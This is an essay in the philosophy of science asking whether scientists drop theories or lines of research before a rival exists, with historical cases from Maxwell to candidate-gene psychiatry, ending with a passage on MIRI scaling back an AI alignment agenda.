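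Maxwell's later work makes this hard to believe. In 1860 he had also predicted that the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flow, does not depend on its density. The available measurements suggested otherwise, and he expected this prediction to refute the theory too. He then tested the prediction himself and found that the viscosity of air is constant over a wide range of densities. Those who analysed the earlier measurements had assumed that viscosity falls smoothly to zero as a gas becomes thinner, but it falls only at very low densities. By 1866 Maxwell had developed a better version of the theory, and in *On the Dynamical Theory of Gases* he claimed that it explained a great variety of phenomena that no one had explained otherwise.

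Kline could rightly reply that scientists may work on a theory they have rejected, so Maxwell's continued work does not establish what he believed. His lecture *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies* (1875) is better evidence. He called the problem of motions inside the molecule the greatest difficulty the theory had yet met, and admitted that some of its consequences seemed irreconcilable with experiment. But he inferred that "something essential" was missing from the statement of the theory, which suggests that he thought it incomplete but repairable. He also presented other results as successes, such as the law that equal volumes of different gases at the same temperature and pressure contain the same number of molecules. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, in *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory*, reads the lecture as an argument for molecules by someone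 who knew he could not prove his case experimentally.

Other physicists did not abandon the theory either. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that a molecule of two atoms has only five effective ways to store energy, because collisions do not change its rotation about the line joining the atoms. This gives a ratio of specific heats of 7/5, or 1.4. Maxwell did not accept the suggestion and still regarded the problem as unsolved. *On the ratio of the specific heats of the paraffins* reports experiments from the 1890s meant to clarify how energy is distributed within a molecule. In a lecture of 1900, published the next year, Kelvin called Maxwell and Boltzmann's doctrine about the sharing of energy one of two clouds over physics. Physicists resolved the difficulty only in the twentieth century with quantum theory, which implies that some internal motions take up almost no energy at ordinary temperatures.

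Scientists did not reject the kinetic theory as a framework before a rival existed. Maxwell rejected a particular picture of molecules in 1860, but this was only a hypothesis within the theory. His argument is more useful as an example of what evidence can show without a competing theory. It covered a whole class of mechanisms and gave good reason to think that at least one general assumption was wrong, though no one could yet say which. Sceptics could work instead on thermodynamics, which explained many properties of gases without any assumptions about molecules, but it did not explain what was wrong with Maxwell's picture of them.

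Kline compared Maxwell's reasoning with Newton's refutation of the accepted law of refraction, which implied that sunlight passing through a prism should form a circular image. The image was oblong, and Newton showed that better measurements could not remove the discrepancy. But he published the result in 1672 together with his own explanation, that a prism bends different colours by different amounts. The case therefore provides little evidence that scientists reject theories without alternatives.

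### Kelvin's vortex atoms

In 1867 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of whirling fluid. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had shown mathematically that such rings would last for ever in a fluid without friction. Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him a simple apparatus for making smoke rings, and within a few weeks Kelvin was arguing that rings in a perfect fluid filling all space would be as permanent as hard atoms. They could also vibrate, which might explain why each element emits its own colours. Sodium, for instance, emits two yellow lines close together, and he suggested that its atom might consist of two linked rings.

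*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh 2002) traces how physicists developed the vortex theory of atoms and gave it up. The theory appealed to them because it was simple, requiring only one fluid and its motion, but its mathematics was difficult. Tait thought that a full analysis of one collision between two vortex rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. Supporters could therefore blame most of the theory's failures on the state of mathematics.

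Some failures of the vortex atom theory were harder to excuse. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds objected that a vortex ring slows down when it gains energy, but sound travels faster through a hotter gas, which is difficult to explain if the gas molecules are slowing down. In 1896 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald discussed another problem. A mercury atom is about 200 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If both were thin rings, the mercury atom would need a radius 14 times as large and a volume about 2,800 times as large, which conflicted with experiment. FitzGerald did not reject the theory but suggested thicker rings or worm-shaped vortices. Kragh comments that the theory could also have explained a different atomic weight for chlorine.

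Kelvin seems to have lost confidence in his vortex theory of the atom around 1887. After failing for years to prove that a vortex ring is stable, he decided that it is unstable and must eventually disperse. He also could not explain gravity, electricity or magnetism with vortices. He later wrote to the American physicist Silas Holman, "With great regret I abandon the idea that a mere configuration of motion suffices." In the same letter he said he expected people to understand the nature of an atom one day, so he had not given up the problem.

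J. J. Thomson, a Cambridge physicist unrelated to Kelvin, had used vortex rings in the early 1880s to explain how atoms combine. By 1890 he had quietly stopped most of his work on the theory as an account of matter, possibly because it had failed as the basis for a new theory of gases. Kelvin had stopped believing the theory, but Thomson told Holman that he knew of nothing it was "manifestly incapable" of explaining, and that he still considered an explanation in terms of vortices the goal to aim for. William Hicks kept working on vortex atoms until 1898, and in 1903 the American physicist Albert Michelson still thought that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not".

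The theory of electrons eventually replaced vortex atoms. In 1894 Joseph Larmor, who had been trying to use vortex atoms in a theory of electricity and light, switched to electrons, which he pictured as charged points in the ether. That August he wrote that it was "a very indefinite question" how far his new theory could replace the old one. J. J. Thomson published his experiments on the electron in 1897 and a detailed model of an atom containing electrons in 1904. Kelvin had given up vortex atoms about seven years, and Thomson about four years, before Larmor proposed even a tentative replacement.

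Another account of matter, in which atoms are small solid bodies, was still available during those years. Kelvin had said in 1884 that a gas molecule must be either a little elastic solid or a pattern of motion in a liquid. He disliked solid atoms because they explained the properties of matter only by attributing those properties to the atoms, and he did not turn to them when he abandoned vortices. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh 2012) reports that critics of mechanics from about 1890 also proposed basing physics on energy, the ether or the electromagnetic field. If solid atoms count as a rival, Kelvin is a counterexample only to the claim that a scientist who rejects one theory must accept another. If only an equally fundamental theory of matter counts, nothing was ready to replace the vortex atom.

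The case is also less damaging to Kuhn than it might seem, because hardly any community had accepted the theory. Few physicists outside Britain and the United States paid attention to it. Even its admirers usually called it "promising" or "ingenious" and seldom called it correct. Its decline mainly shows that scientists can stop pursuing a theory because it has made too little progress. Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion" and thinks that the programme began to degenerate, in Lakatos's sense, soon after it started. Lakatos would not have objected to physicists leaving it.

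The physicists who dropped vortex atoms kept many of the tools they had developed for studying them. In the 1890s Thomson used the mathematics of vortex filaments to describe lines of electric force. In his 1904 paper he modified his earlier calculations of which arrangements of vortex rings were stable and applied them to rings of electrons.

### The last years of the old quantum theory

The quantum theory of the atom that physicists used in the early 1920s had a much stronger claim to be a paradigm. Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons move round the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. Arnold Sommerfeld later added elliptical orbits and used them to explain fine details of the hydrogen spectrum. Physicists calculated orbits with classical mechanics, then used quantum rules to decide which ones an atom could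 have. The method worked very well for hydrogen, which has one electron.

The old quantum theory failed for helium, which has two electrons that repel each other. In 1923 Max Born and Werner Heisenberg calculated the energies of excited helium atoms by methods that astronomers had developed for planetary orbits, and the results disagreed with the measured spectrum. Born had no other theory to offer, but he wrote that year that new physical hypotheses would probably not be enough and that physicists would have to rebuild their whole system of concepts. This comes close to rejection in Kline's sense, since Born thought the theory was wrong in a way no ordinary repair could fix.

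Wolfgang Pauli's complaints, which Kuhn quotes in *The Response to Crisis*, are weaker evidence than Born's statement. Some months before Heisenberg's paper of July 1925, Pauli told a friend that physics was "again terribly confused" and too difficult for him, and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Someone could say this about a theory that was true but very hard to apply, whereas Born's statement addresses the theory's concepts and not only a physicist's mood.

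Physicists also had no rival to the theory of atomic structure during these two years. The theory that Bohr, Kramers and Slater published in 1924 was mainly about how atoms exchange energy with light, and it did not help with the problem of helium. Physicists were increasingly convinced that they needed a new mechanics, which Born was already calling "quantum mechanics" in 1924, but this conviction does not count as a rival theory.

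They therefore went on using the old theory, but more and more selectively. Bohr's correspondence principle required the results of quantum theory to agree with those of classical physics for very large orbits. Hendrik Kramers and Heisenberg used it to work out how atoms scatter light, and obtained formulas that referred to jumps between states and no longer to orbits. In July 1925 Heisenberg went further and gave up trying to describe an electron's path. He kept the form of the classical equation of motion but replaced the electron's position with a table of quantities for all the possible jumps. He also rewrote the old quantum condition in these terms, and could hardly have developed his new theory without the one he was replacing.

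In the years before 1925, some of the people who knew the old quantum theory best concluded that it was fundamentally wrong, though they had no rival to compare it with. Their disbelief affected their work. Heisenberg was willing to give up orbits partly because he and his colleagues no longer expected better calculations of orbits to save the theory. Not everybody had lost faith to the same degree, since Sommerfeld published a new edition of his standard textbook on the theory in 1924. Kuhn can describe all this as a crisis of the kind he expected.

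Less than five months after the letter about the comedian, Pauli wrote that Heisenberg's mechanics had given him "hope and joy in life". He added that it did not solve the riddle but made it possible to move forward again. Nobody had yet used the new mechanics to derive the spectrum of hydrogen, the great success of the old theory. Pauli did so himself within weeks. A promising way to continue had therefore been enough for him to take up the new programme before it met Lakatos's requirement that a better theory explain what its predecessor got right.

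### The answers compared

| Case | Accepted or only pursued? | Rival at the time? | What did people give up? | Did they keep the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption account of the dark lines, 1836–1859 | A hypothesis that guided Brewster's work | Yes, but only weak ones | Forbes gave up belief; Brewster became undecided | Yes |
| Kinetic theory of gases, from 1860 | Accepted by many physicists | Thermodynamics, for part of the subject | Particular models of the molecule | Yes |
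| Vortex atoms, about 1887–1894 | Pursued, mostly in Britain | Solid atoms, but no equally fundamental theory | Kelvin gave up belief; J. J. Thomson gave up most work on it | Yes |
| Old quantum theory, 1923–1925 | Accepted | No | Some leading physicists gave up belief, but not use or work | Yes |

The old quantum theory is the best counterexample to the descriptive reading, provided that rejecting a theory means believing it false and beyond repair. Leading physicists rejected it in this sense before a rival was available, though the case does not show that their whole community did. It does not refute Kuhn's claim that scientists keep working within a paradigm until they have another, because Born and Heisenberg did so. The case also counts against the normative reading, because a rule requiring Born to keep believing in electron orbits until July 1925 would have required him to ignore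 good evidence and might have delayed the search for a better theory.

The vortex atom theory is a counterexample to the claim that scientists leave one research programme only by accepting another. It is weaker evidence about accepted paradigms, because few physicists had ever relied on it. The case of the dark lines is a counterexample only at the level of hypotheses. Forbes was wrong to reject the absorption account, so a defender of the normative reading can use the case as a warning. Maxwell's work on specific heats is not a counterexample to any of the three readings.

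The old quantum theory also makes the constitutive reading look implausible. Defenders of that reading would have to say either that Born still accepted the theory in 1923, despite what he wrote, or that he was outside science while he helped to create quantum mechanics.

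## Lines of research that closed with their question unanswered, and tests of the general claim

The physicists who gave up vortex atoms and electron orbits kept working on the structure of matter and soon had better theories of it. In other fields, people have stopped a line of research and left its main question open for decades. Psychologists gradually stopped studying whether a chemical could carry memories from one animal to another. Psychiatric geneticists decided to give up their first method of finding the genes behind depression. Machine translation research in the United States shrank because the government stopped funding most of it.

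### The chemical transfer of memory

In the 1950s James McConnell, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, trained flatworms by shining a light on them and then giving them an electric shock. After enough repetitions the worms contracted as soon as the light came on. A flatworm cut in two grows into two whole animals, and in 1959 McConnell and his colleagues reported that worms regrown from tails remembered the training about as well as worms regrown from heads. McConnell suspected a chemical found throughout the body stored the memory. In 1962 he reported that untrained worms responded to the light more often after eating trained worms than after eating untrained ones. He thought the chemical was RNA, a molecule cells use to carry genetic information.

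But trained worms have also had more light, shocks and handling than untrained ones. Hartry and colleagues (1964) fed some worms on untrained worms that they had handled or exposed to light, and these did about as well as worms fed on trained ones. Perhaps the meal made a worm generally more excitable and transferred no particular memory.

By 1965 several groups were reporting similar effects in rats. In one experiment, rats learned to go to a food cup when they heard a click, and untrained rats injected with RNA from the trained rats' brains seemed more likely to do the same. William Byrne and twenty-two co-authors from several laboratories tried to reproduce such results. *Memory Transfer*, their 1966 report in *Science*, described eighteen experiments that gave no clear evidence of transfer. But they did not want colleagues to abandon the subject. They pointed out that failures are common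 when nobody yet knows which experimental conditions matter.

Georges Ungar, a pharmacologist in Houston, continued for another decade. He gave rats a shock whenever they entered a dark box, and found that mice injected with extracts of the rats' brains also avoided the dark. He used the brains of about 4,000 rats to isolate what he believed was the active substance, a short chain of amino acids he named scotophobin, from the Greek for fear of the dark. *Nature* published his account in 1972 with a long critique by one of the paper's referees, Walter Stewart, who doubted the chemistry. Ungar died in 1977, and hardly anyone took up his work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, in *The Golem* (1993), concluded that nobody had quite disproved memory transfer. Other scientists had grown tired of it, and its main advocates had lost their credibility.

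Many laboratories had tried memory transfer, but few neuroscientists had accepted it. They also had a rival theory, proposed by Donald Hebb in 1949, that learning strengthens the connections between nerve cells. By the early 1970s, experiments on sea slugs and rabbits were giving it good support. An injected chemical could hardly rebuild the right connections in another animal's brain, although Ungar tried to reconcile the two ideas by suggesting that his molecules labelled particular nerve pathways. Neuroscientists kept studying how brains store memories but stopped investigating why some experimenters had obtained positive results with memory transfer. The episode is a poor counterexample to the replacement thesis because the field had not accepted memory transfer and already had an alternative, but it does show that research can end before anyone settles the question.

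A few laboratories have since returned to the subject. Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin (2013) trained flatworms with automated equipment, which removes much of the experimenter's influence, and found traces of the training in worms that had regrown their heads. In 2018 David Glanzman's group in Los Angeles gave sea slugs a series of shocks to the tail, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. The group then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones. The recipients withdrew for about 40 seconds on average, while slugs that had received RNA from untrained animals withdrew for only a few seconds. The groups were small, and a stronger reflex is much simpler than the memory of a particular event, so the old worry about general excitability applies too. Still, these experiments use tools that McConnell did not have, so neuroscientists had in effect, without deciding to, shelved memory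 transfer in Kuhn's sense.

### Candidate genes for depression

A candidate-gene study begins with a guess about biology. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, so psychiatric geneticists asked whether people with a certain variant of a serotonin-related gene were more often depressed. The best-known study, by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2003), followed 847 young New Zealanders. It found that stressful events led to depression more often in people with one version of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns serotonin to the cells that released it.

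Hundreds of participants are enough only if single genes have large effects. Researchers could hope for this, according to *Psychiatric Genomics*, because a few early studies of other conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, had found common variants with effects big enough to show up in small samples.

An invented example shows why this hope matters. Suppose 30% of the copies of a gene in healthy people carry a certain variant, and the odds of finding it are 1.5 times as high in patients. A study with about 210 patients and 210 healthy people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the odds are only 1.05 times as high, the study needs about 15,500 people in each group. A small study will then usually find nothing, and any difference it does find is quite likely to be due to chance.

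According to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of research on the causes of depression, researchers published more than 1,500 studies of variants in more than 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. Most of the studies were too small to detect weak effects. In 2018 a group of experts advised the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) to abandon candidate genes as a way of discovering genes and to use large, unbiased association studies instead, according to NIMH's *NAMHC Genomics Workgroup Research Recommendations Summary*. NIMH's *Towards a Genomic Psychiatry* reports that the institute's advisory council approved the group's report after a "spirited discussion".

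Richard Border and colleagues (2019) then tested the old hypotheses directly. They took the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression and looked for effects in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They used several measures of depression, and also checked whether a variant mattered only in people who had suffered some hardship, as Caspi's group had claimed for the serotonin transporter. They found no clear evidence for any of the variants, either alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, which tested another set of candidate genes and also found no significant associations, cites Border's result as a reason to be cautious about the whole approach.

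One can draw a conclusion from Border's result without knowing which genes do affect depression. If the serotonin transporter gene had an effect as large as the early studies reported, samples of this size would almost certainly have revealed it, whereas finding nothing is expected if it has no such effect. Rejecting a hypothesis without a rival is easier in cases like this, where it is easy to estimate how probable the result is if the hypothesis is false.

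The field did have an alternative, though, in genome-wide association studies, which compare hundreds of thousands of variants across all the chromosomes without any prior guess about which ones matter. Because a 5% threshold would produce thousands of false positives across so many comparisons, researchers use a much stricter one, about one in twenty million. In the invented example, this raises the number of people needed to detect the smaller effect from 15,500 to about 78,000 in each group. Duncan (2019) points out that most findings from such studies across medicine have held up.

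Whether these studies were a rival depends on the question. They plainly offered another way to find out which variants raise the risk of depression, and they rested on a different assumption, that many variants might each have a tiny effect. But people had chosen the candidate genes because they hoped to explain depression, for instance as a fault in the serotonin system, and a list of variants does not explain anything by itself. *Mendelian randomization integrating GWAS and eQTL data*, a 2021 study of which genes the variants act through, describes their biological interpretation in its abstract as largely unknown. Geneticists had replaced a method of discovery, but they had given up a set of explanations without having others of the same kind.

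The timing also matters for Lakatos's version of the thesis, which requires a successor with some successes of its own. In 2013 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium pooled data on more than 9,000 people with depression and found no variant that passed the strict threshold. The first convincing results came in 2015. Anyone who gave up candidate genes before then had an alternative to work on, but it had not yet produced a gene for depression. By 2018, when NIMH's advisers recommended a general change of course, researchers using it had identified dozens of variants.

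Some researchers still choose genes in advance. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment*, from 2026, tested whether immune genes affect depression differently in people who were abused or neglected as children. The researchers examined five kinds of maltreatment in 749 people, 99 of whom had depression, and recorded 717 interactions. In a second sample of 509 people, almost none of these survived correction for the number of tests. When the researchers relaxed the threshold to 5%, 75 of the 717 findings reappeared, or about 10%. Chance alone would produce about 5% if the tests were independent, but tests on neighbouring genes are not. Small samples are still a problem, but researchers now expect to have to repeat such a result in a second sample before anyone will believe it.

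### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

American government agencies began to fund machine translation on a large scale in the 1950s, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. In a 1954 demonstration, a computer translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Ten years later nobody had a system that could reliably translate ordinary texts.

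Some researchers had already decided that the goal was out of reach. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first to work on machine translation full-time, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" must mean an enclosure for children here, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A computer would need the same knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could give it everything people know about the world. He recommended using machines to assist human translators.

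In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no shortage of human translators. It also found that people had to correct the computers' output before it was of much use, which removed most of the savings. According to John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation."

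The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with the help of computers, and practical aids such as automatic dictionaries. But federal money for machine translation itself almost disappeared, and according to Hutchins there was very little research on it in the United States for more than a decade.

Machine translation was a line of research that people pursued rather than a theory they accepted. The funders decided to stop paying for it while many of the people working on it still believed in it. Whether the funders had an alternative depends on how the problem is described. If the aim was to get Russian documents into English, human translators were an excellent rival, and the committee compared them with the machines on cost and quality. But employing human translators would not explain how a machine could translate,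 and the committee had no new approach to that question to replace the existing ones. A funding body can therefore satisfy the replacement thesis as it describes the problem, and still close a line of research that has no replacement.

Work on machine translation continued outside the American research programmes. Peter Toma, who had worked on the early Russian system at Georgetown University, developed a commercial one called Systran, which the US Air Force began to use in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later. A group in Montreal built a system that translated weather forecasts from English into French every day from 1977. Neither system produced the polished translations that Bar-Hillel had in mind. Systran gave readers a rough idea of a document's contents, and the Montreal system worked because weather forecasts use few words and simple sentences.

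These successes suggest that the committee underestimated how useful imperfect translation could be. Hutchins also criticises it for considering only the needs of American agencies, which mostly wanted Russian translated into English. The long-term effect of the loss of funding is harder to judge. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to use the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely one phrase was to be a translation of another. This approach led to much better systems, but it needed large collections of electronic text and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. Another decade of work on hand-written grammar rules might have contributed little to it, but a larger field might have had more people ready to try statistical methods as soon as computers were fast enough. Nobody can tell what would have happened, so the case does not show that the committee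 was wrong to advise against further spending, though it does show that a correct forecast for the next few years can be a poor guide to whether a problem is soluble.

### An attempt to test the thesis across many cases

Single episodes can show that people sometimes stop a line of research without a replacement, but not how often. In the 1980s a group of historians and philosophers tried to test general claims about scientific change against a larger set of cases, and published the results in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*. According to Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, the editors, Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan, thought this was necessary because Kuhn, Lakatos and others had claimed to base their accounts on history, but had mostly used it for illustration and had never tested the accounts systematically. The editors wanted many scholars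 to work together, each comparing one historical episode with claims from a common list.

The list came from the 1986 catalogue by Laudan and colleagues, in which the replacement thesis is number 10. The catalogue is far too long to test in full on every case, so the contributors worked with a selection. The conclusions the editors singled out concern claims other than the replacement thesis. They found that large frameworks exist and matter in the physical sciences. They found little support for the claims that scientists attach special importance to novel predictions or that anomalies hardly trouble them.

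The finding on anomalies bears indirectly on the replacement thesis. Kuhn and Lakatos both argued from the premise that scientists tolerate anomalies, and their argument is weaker if scientists take anomalies more seriously than that. But the finding does not refute Thesis 10, because scientists can worry a great deal about an anomaly and still keep their framework until they have another.

The catalogue also attributes to Kuhn and Lakatos the claim that empirical difficulties become grounds for rejecting a framework only if they persistently resist solution. To test Thesis 10 separately from this claim, a historian has to find a framework with persistent difficulties and no available alternative, and then see whether the community kept it. If an alternative was available all along, nothing the community did could have contradicted the thesis. Much of the catalogue concerns how new frameworks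 appear, what successors keep from their predecessors and how scientists switch between them, and a historian studying these questions will naturally choose episodes that have a successor.

The book did include at least one line of research that came to nothing. Arthur Diamond wrote about polywater, a supposed new form of water that many chemists studied in the late 1960s. They gave it up when they traced its odd properties to impurities in the samples, so even here there was a rival explanation.

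Perry describes other limits of the project. All the cases came from the physical sciences, and only one author studied each. The editors also had to translate every claim into neutral language, which removed its normative content, so the results could count only against the descriptive reading of the replacement thesis. The philosopher Thomas Nickles had objected more generally, in a 1986 response to the catalogue, that the most useful methods in science nearly always depend on the subject and the circumstances. In the book, the editors accepted that science might have no general patterns of change but argued that only a sustained search could establish this. That is reasonable, but their search included too few cases of fields without an alternative to settle the replacement thesis either way.

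### Scientonomy and the law of inertia

The most explicit recent defence of the replacement thesis as a general law comes from scientonomy, which its members describe as a science of science. A community formed in Toronto in 2015 to develop the theory that Hakob Barseghyan had published that year. According to the textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change*, the theory's first law, a law of inertia, is that an element of a community's accepted theories and methods remains in place unless other elements replace it. The chapter acknowledges that most historians and philosophers of science have not accepted the theory.

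Under another law, the elements a community accepts at any one time are always compatible by its own standards. This law and the law of inertia together imply the theorem that a community rejects a theory only when it accepts something incompatible with it. Theories can be compatible in this sense even if they are logically inconsistent. Physicists accept both general relativity and quantum mechanics, which conflict over what happens inside a black hole, because they regard both as good approximations in different domains.

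The chapter's main example is the modern synthesis in biology, which combines natural selection with genetics. According to the chapter, even strong supporters now think two of its central claims are inadequate, but biologists still accept it because no competitor has met their standards. This seems to match the replacement thesis exactly, but the chapter also allows a much weaker kind of replacement. If a community stops accepting that the Moon is made of cheese and accepts that it is not, the second theory has replaced the first, because "the negation of a theory is still a theory". By that standard, Born would already have had a replacement for the existing quantum theory in 1923, when he thought it was fundamentally wrong.

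Machado-Marques and Patton (2021), in *Scientific Error and Error Handling*, consider cases in which scientists discover that they should never have accepted a theory by their own standards, and simply withdraw it. They argue that in most such cases the scientists accept some other claim about the world that conflicts with the theory. In the remaining cases, scientists accept only that there is not enough reason to believe the theory. Machado-Marques and Patton count this as a replacement too, although it is a claim about the evidence rather than the theory's subject matter.

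The community's members do not want their laws to be true by definition. Sarwar and Fraser cite a rule that the opposite of a law must at least be conceivable. In *Reformulating the Second Law*, Patton, Overgaard and Barseghyan (2017) apply a similar test to another of the laws. Under this test, a law is not a tautology if it forbids something logically possible.

By that test the law of inertia is not quite empty. Under the law, a community cannot deliberately stop accepting a theory unless it accepts that the theory is false or that the evidence for it is too weak. It cannot do so merely because a government ordered it to or because its members had become bored. Either claim against the theory must also meet the community's usual standards for acceptance, so scientists cannot drop a theory on a whim. But nobody who argued against Kuhn and Lakatos claimed that scientists drop theories for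 no reason. Kline thought that they could reject a theory when the evidence showed it to be false, and the law allows that.

Under a stricter law, only another answer to the same question could replace a theory. "The Moon is not made of cheese" would not qualify, because it does not say what the Moon is made of. This version is substantive and would support Kuhn, but some historical cases count against it. After Border's study, geneticists could say that variation in the serotonin transporter gene does not explain who becomes depressed, but they could not say what does. A defender can reply that the gene's role was only a hypothesis, or that the belief in many small effects had already replaced it. The first reply gives up the claim that the law applies to every theory, large or small. The second treats the belief in many small effects as an answer, even though it does not explain how depression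 arises. It is hard to see how scientonomists can have a law that both fits such cases and supports the replacement thesis.

Oh (2021), in *Element Decay*, describes another way a theory can disappear, called theory decay, in which a community loses the theory through inaction. This differs from rejection without replacement, in which the community considers the theory and decides to drop it. To establish decay, a historian has to show that the same community existed throughout, that it accepted the theory at one time and not later, and that it never decided against it. Oh examined five possible cases, including Damascus steel and Greek fire, an incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire. She found solid evidence of decay only for the knowledge behind the violins made in Cremona.

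Decay would seem to refute the law that theories stay until others replace them. Oh avoids this by treating decay as a phenomenon outside scientonomy, whose laws hold only where a community can adequately remember and pass on what it knows. This restriction is fair if one can check beforehand whether the community had enough libraries, teachers and students. But if the only sign of a shortage is that a theory vanished, the restriction protects the law from every exception of this kind, much as Kuhn's definition of science protects his claim.

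Memory transfer faded like a decaying theory, since no body of neuroscientists ever met to reject it. It does not meet Oh's conditions, because the field had never accepted it and people can still read the papers. But her distinction applies just as well to pursuit. NIMH's advisers gave reasons for deciding against candidate genes, and anyone who disagrees can answer those reasons. With memory transfer, a newcomer has to guess whether people left because the idea had failed or because Ungar had died.

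The scientonomists intend to test their laws on a large scale, using a database of what communities accepted at different times. Barseghyan, Patton and colleagues (2022), in *Scientonomy*, concede that their 2019 conference did not directly assess historical episodes, which they call ironic given the scientonomy community's ambitions. Until someone does this work, the law rests mostly on examples chosen to illustrate it.

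### Why the record favours successions

Any such database will inherit a bias from its source histories toward theories that displaced another. Historians have reason to write about these cases because there are two sides, a dispute and an outcome, and the winners' successors still work in the field. When people leave a failing line of research for unrelated subjects, nobody has much reason to write its history, and their last papers rarely announce that they are giving up. Textbooks begin from what worked, and the 1986 catalogue includes Kuhn's observation that scientists tend to describe a change of framework as progress.

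A small calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that scientists have abandoned sixty frameworks, forty with a rival available and twenty without, and that historians have written about 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The record then contains thirty-six cases that fit the replacement thesis and two that do not. Anyone who ignored how cases came to be in the record would conclude that about 95% of abandoned frameworks had a rival, when the true figure is two-thirds. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.

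The known cases in which work simply stopped are also a biased sample. Memory transfer is well known because its claims were strange and McConnell was an entertaining publicist. People remember the ALPAC report partly because machine translation later succeeded, which makes the committee look foolish. Lines of research that stopped quietly and never revived are missing from this sample, and they may well be the most common kind. Critics of the replacement thesis therefore cannot use the famous cases to estimate how often it fails, any more than its defenders can use famous revolutions to show that it nearly always holds.

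A better test would begin at a fixed date, before anyone knew the outcome. A historian could take every line of research in one year's conference programmes or grant awards and follow each for thirty years, recording whether people stopped working on it, what they said about it when they stopped and what else they could have worked on. Grant awards would miss work that nobody funded, and conference programmes would miss people who had already left. The historian would also have to use only documents from the time to judge what counted as a rival.

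## AI alignment agendas that were dropped or cut back

People seldom announce that they are leaving a failing line of research, but some AI alignment organisations have published their reasons for doing so. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research towards that goal, such as designing AI that is easier to understand or studying how existing systems work internally.

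Many researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no achievement on which everyone builds and that its researchers disagree about what the problem is, which methods suit it and what counts as progress. If they are right, Kuhn's thesis does not apply to alignment, because it covers only fields that have had a first paradigm. The paradigm of machine learning, which most alignment researchers arguably share because they now study neural networks trained in much the same way, provides ways to build capable systems but no agreed way to make them safe. Lakatos's thesis applies more easily, because a single team can have a research programme of its own. It still fits imperfectly, because an agenda has to produce something that works, and its supporters may leave it for being too slow without deciding that any of its assumptions are false.

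### MIRI's search for new foundations

Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a huge set of numbers little by little until the network performs well. Nobody designs the details, so it is hard to know what a network has learned. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began looking for other ways to build AI, so that people could understand and align it.

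MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. This is Duhem's problem again, with the researchers' competence among the assumptions in doubt.

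MIRI stopped partly because the work was going slowly. Soares thought that alignment researchers needed a solution before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He argued that if a project was going slowly enough, they would do better to drop it and try something else. Kelvin, who spent twenty years on vortex atoms, had no such deadline. MIRI did not stop for lack of money. It had received $4.38 million that year from the funder Open Philanthropy alone and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser.

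MIRI had not chosen a replacement. Its leaders considered hosting several approaches, exploring before committing to a new one, or reusing parts of the old theory in later plans. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 projects, and others began different experiments.

That same year, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, published an overview of eleven other proposals for aligning AI. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen, and losing hope in their own project did not make them more optimistic about the others. MIRI's main project therefore had rivals in a loose sense, but MIRI stopped it without accepting any of them. If the problem is defined more narrowly as building alignable AI without gradient descent, the project may have had no rival.

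MIRI had pursued these ideas without accepting them, and no wider community had accepted them either. Soares did not clearly reject them in Kline's sense, since he and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory and thought that someone might repair it. They also did not give up on the problem itself. The case is a good example of an organisation giving up most of its work on a programme before it had another, but it is poor evidence about how communities treat accepted theories. Because MIRI kept most of the research private, outsiders can't easily judge whether the theory deserved to be mostly dropped, and it was hard for another group to continue the work.

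MIRI continued its more mathematical work on the nature of agents alongside the 2017 projects. Scott Garrabrant was developing Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers.

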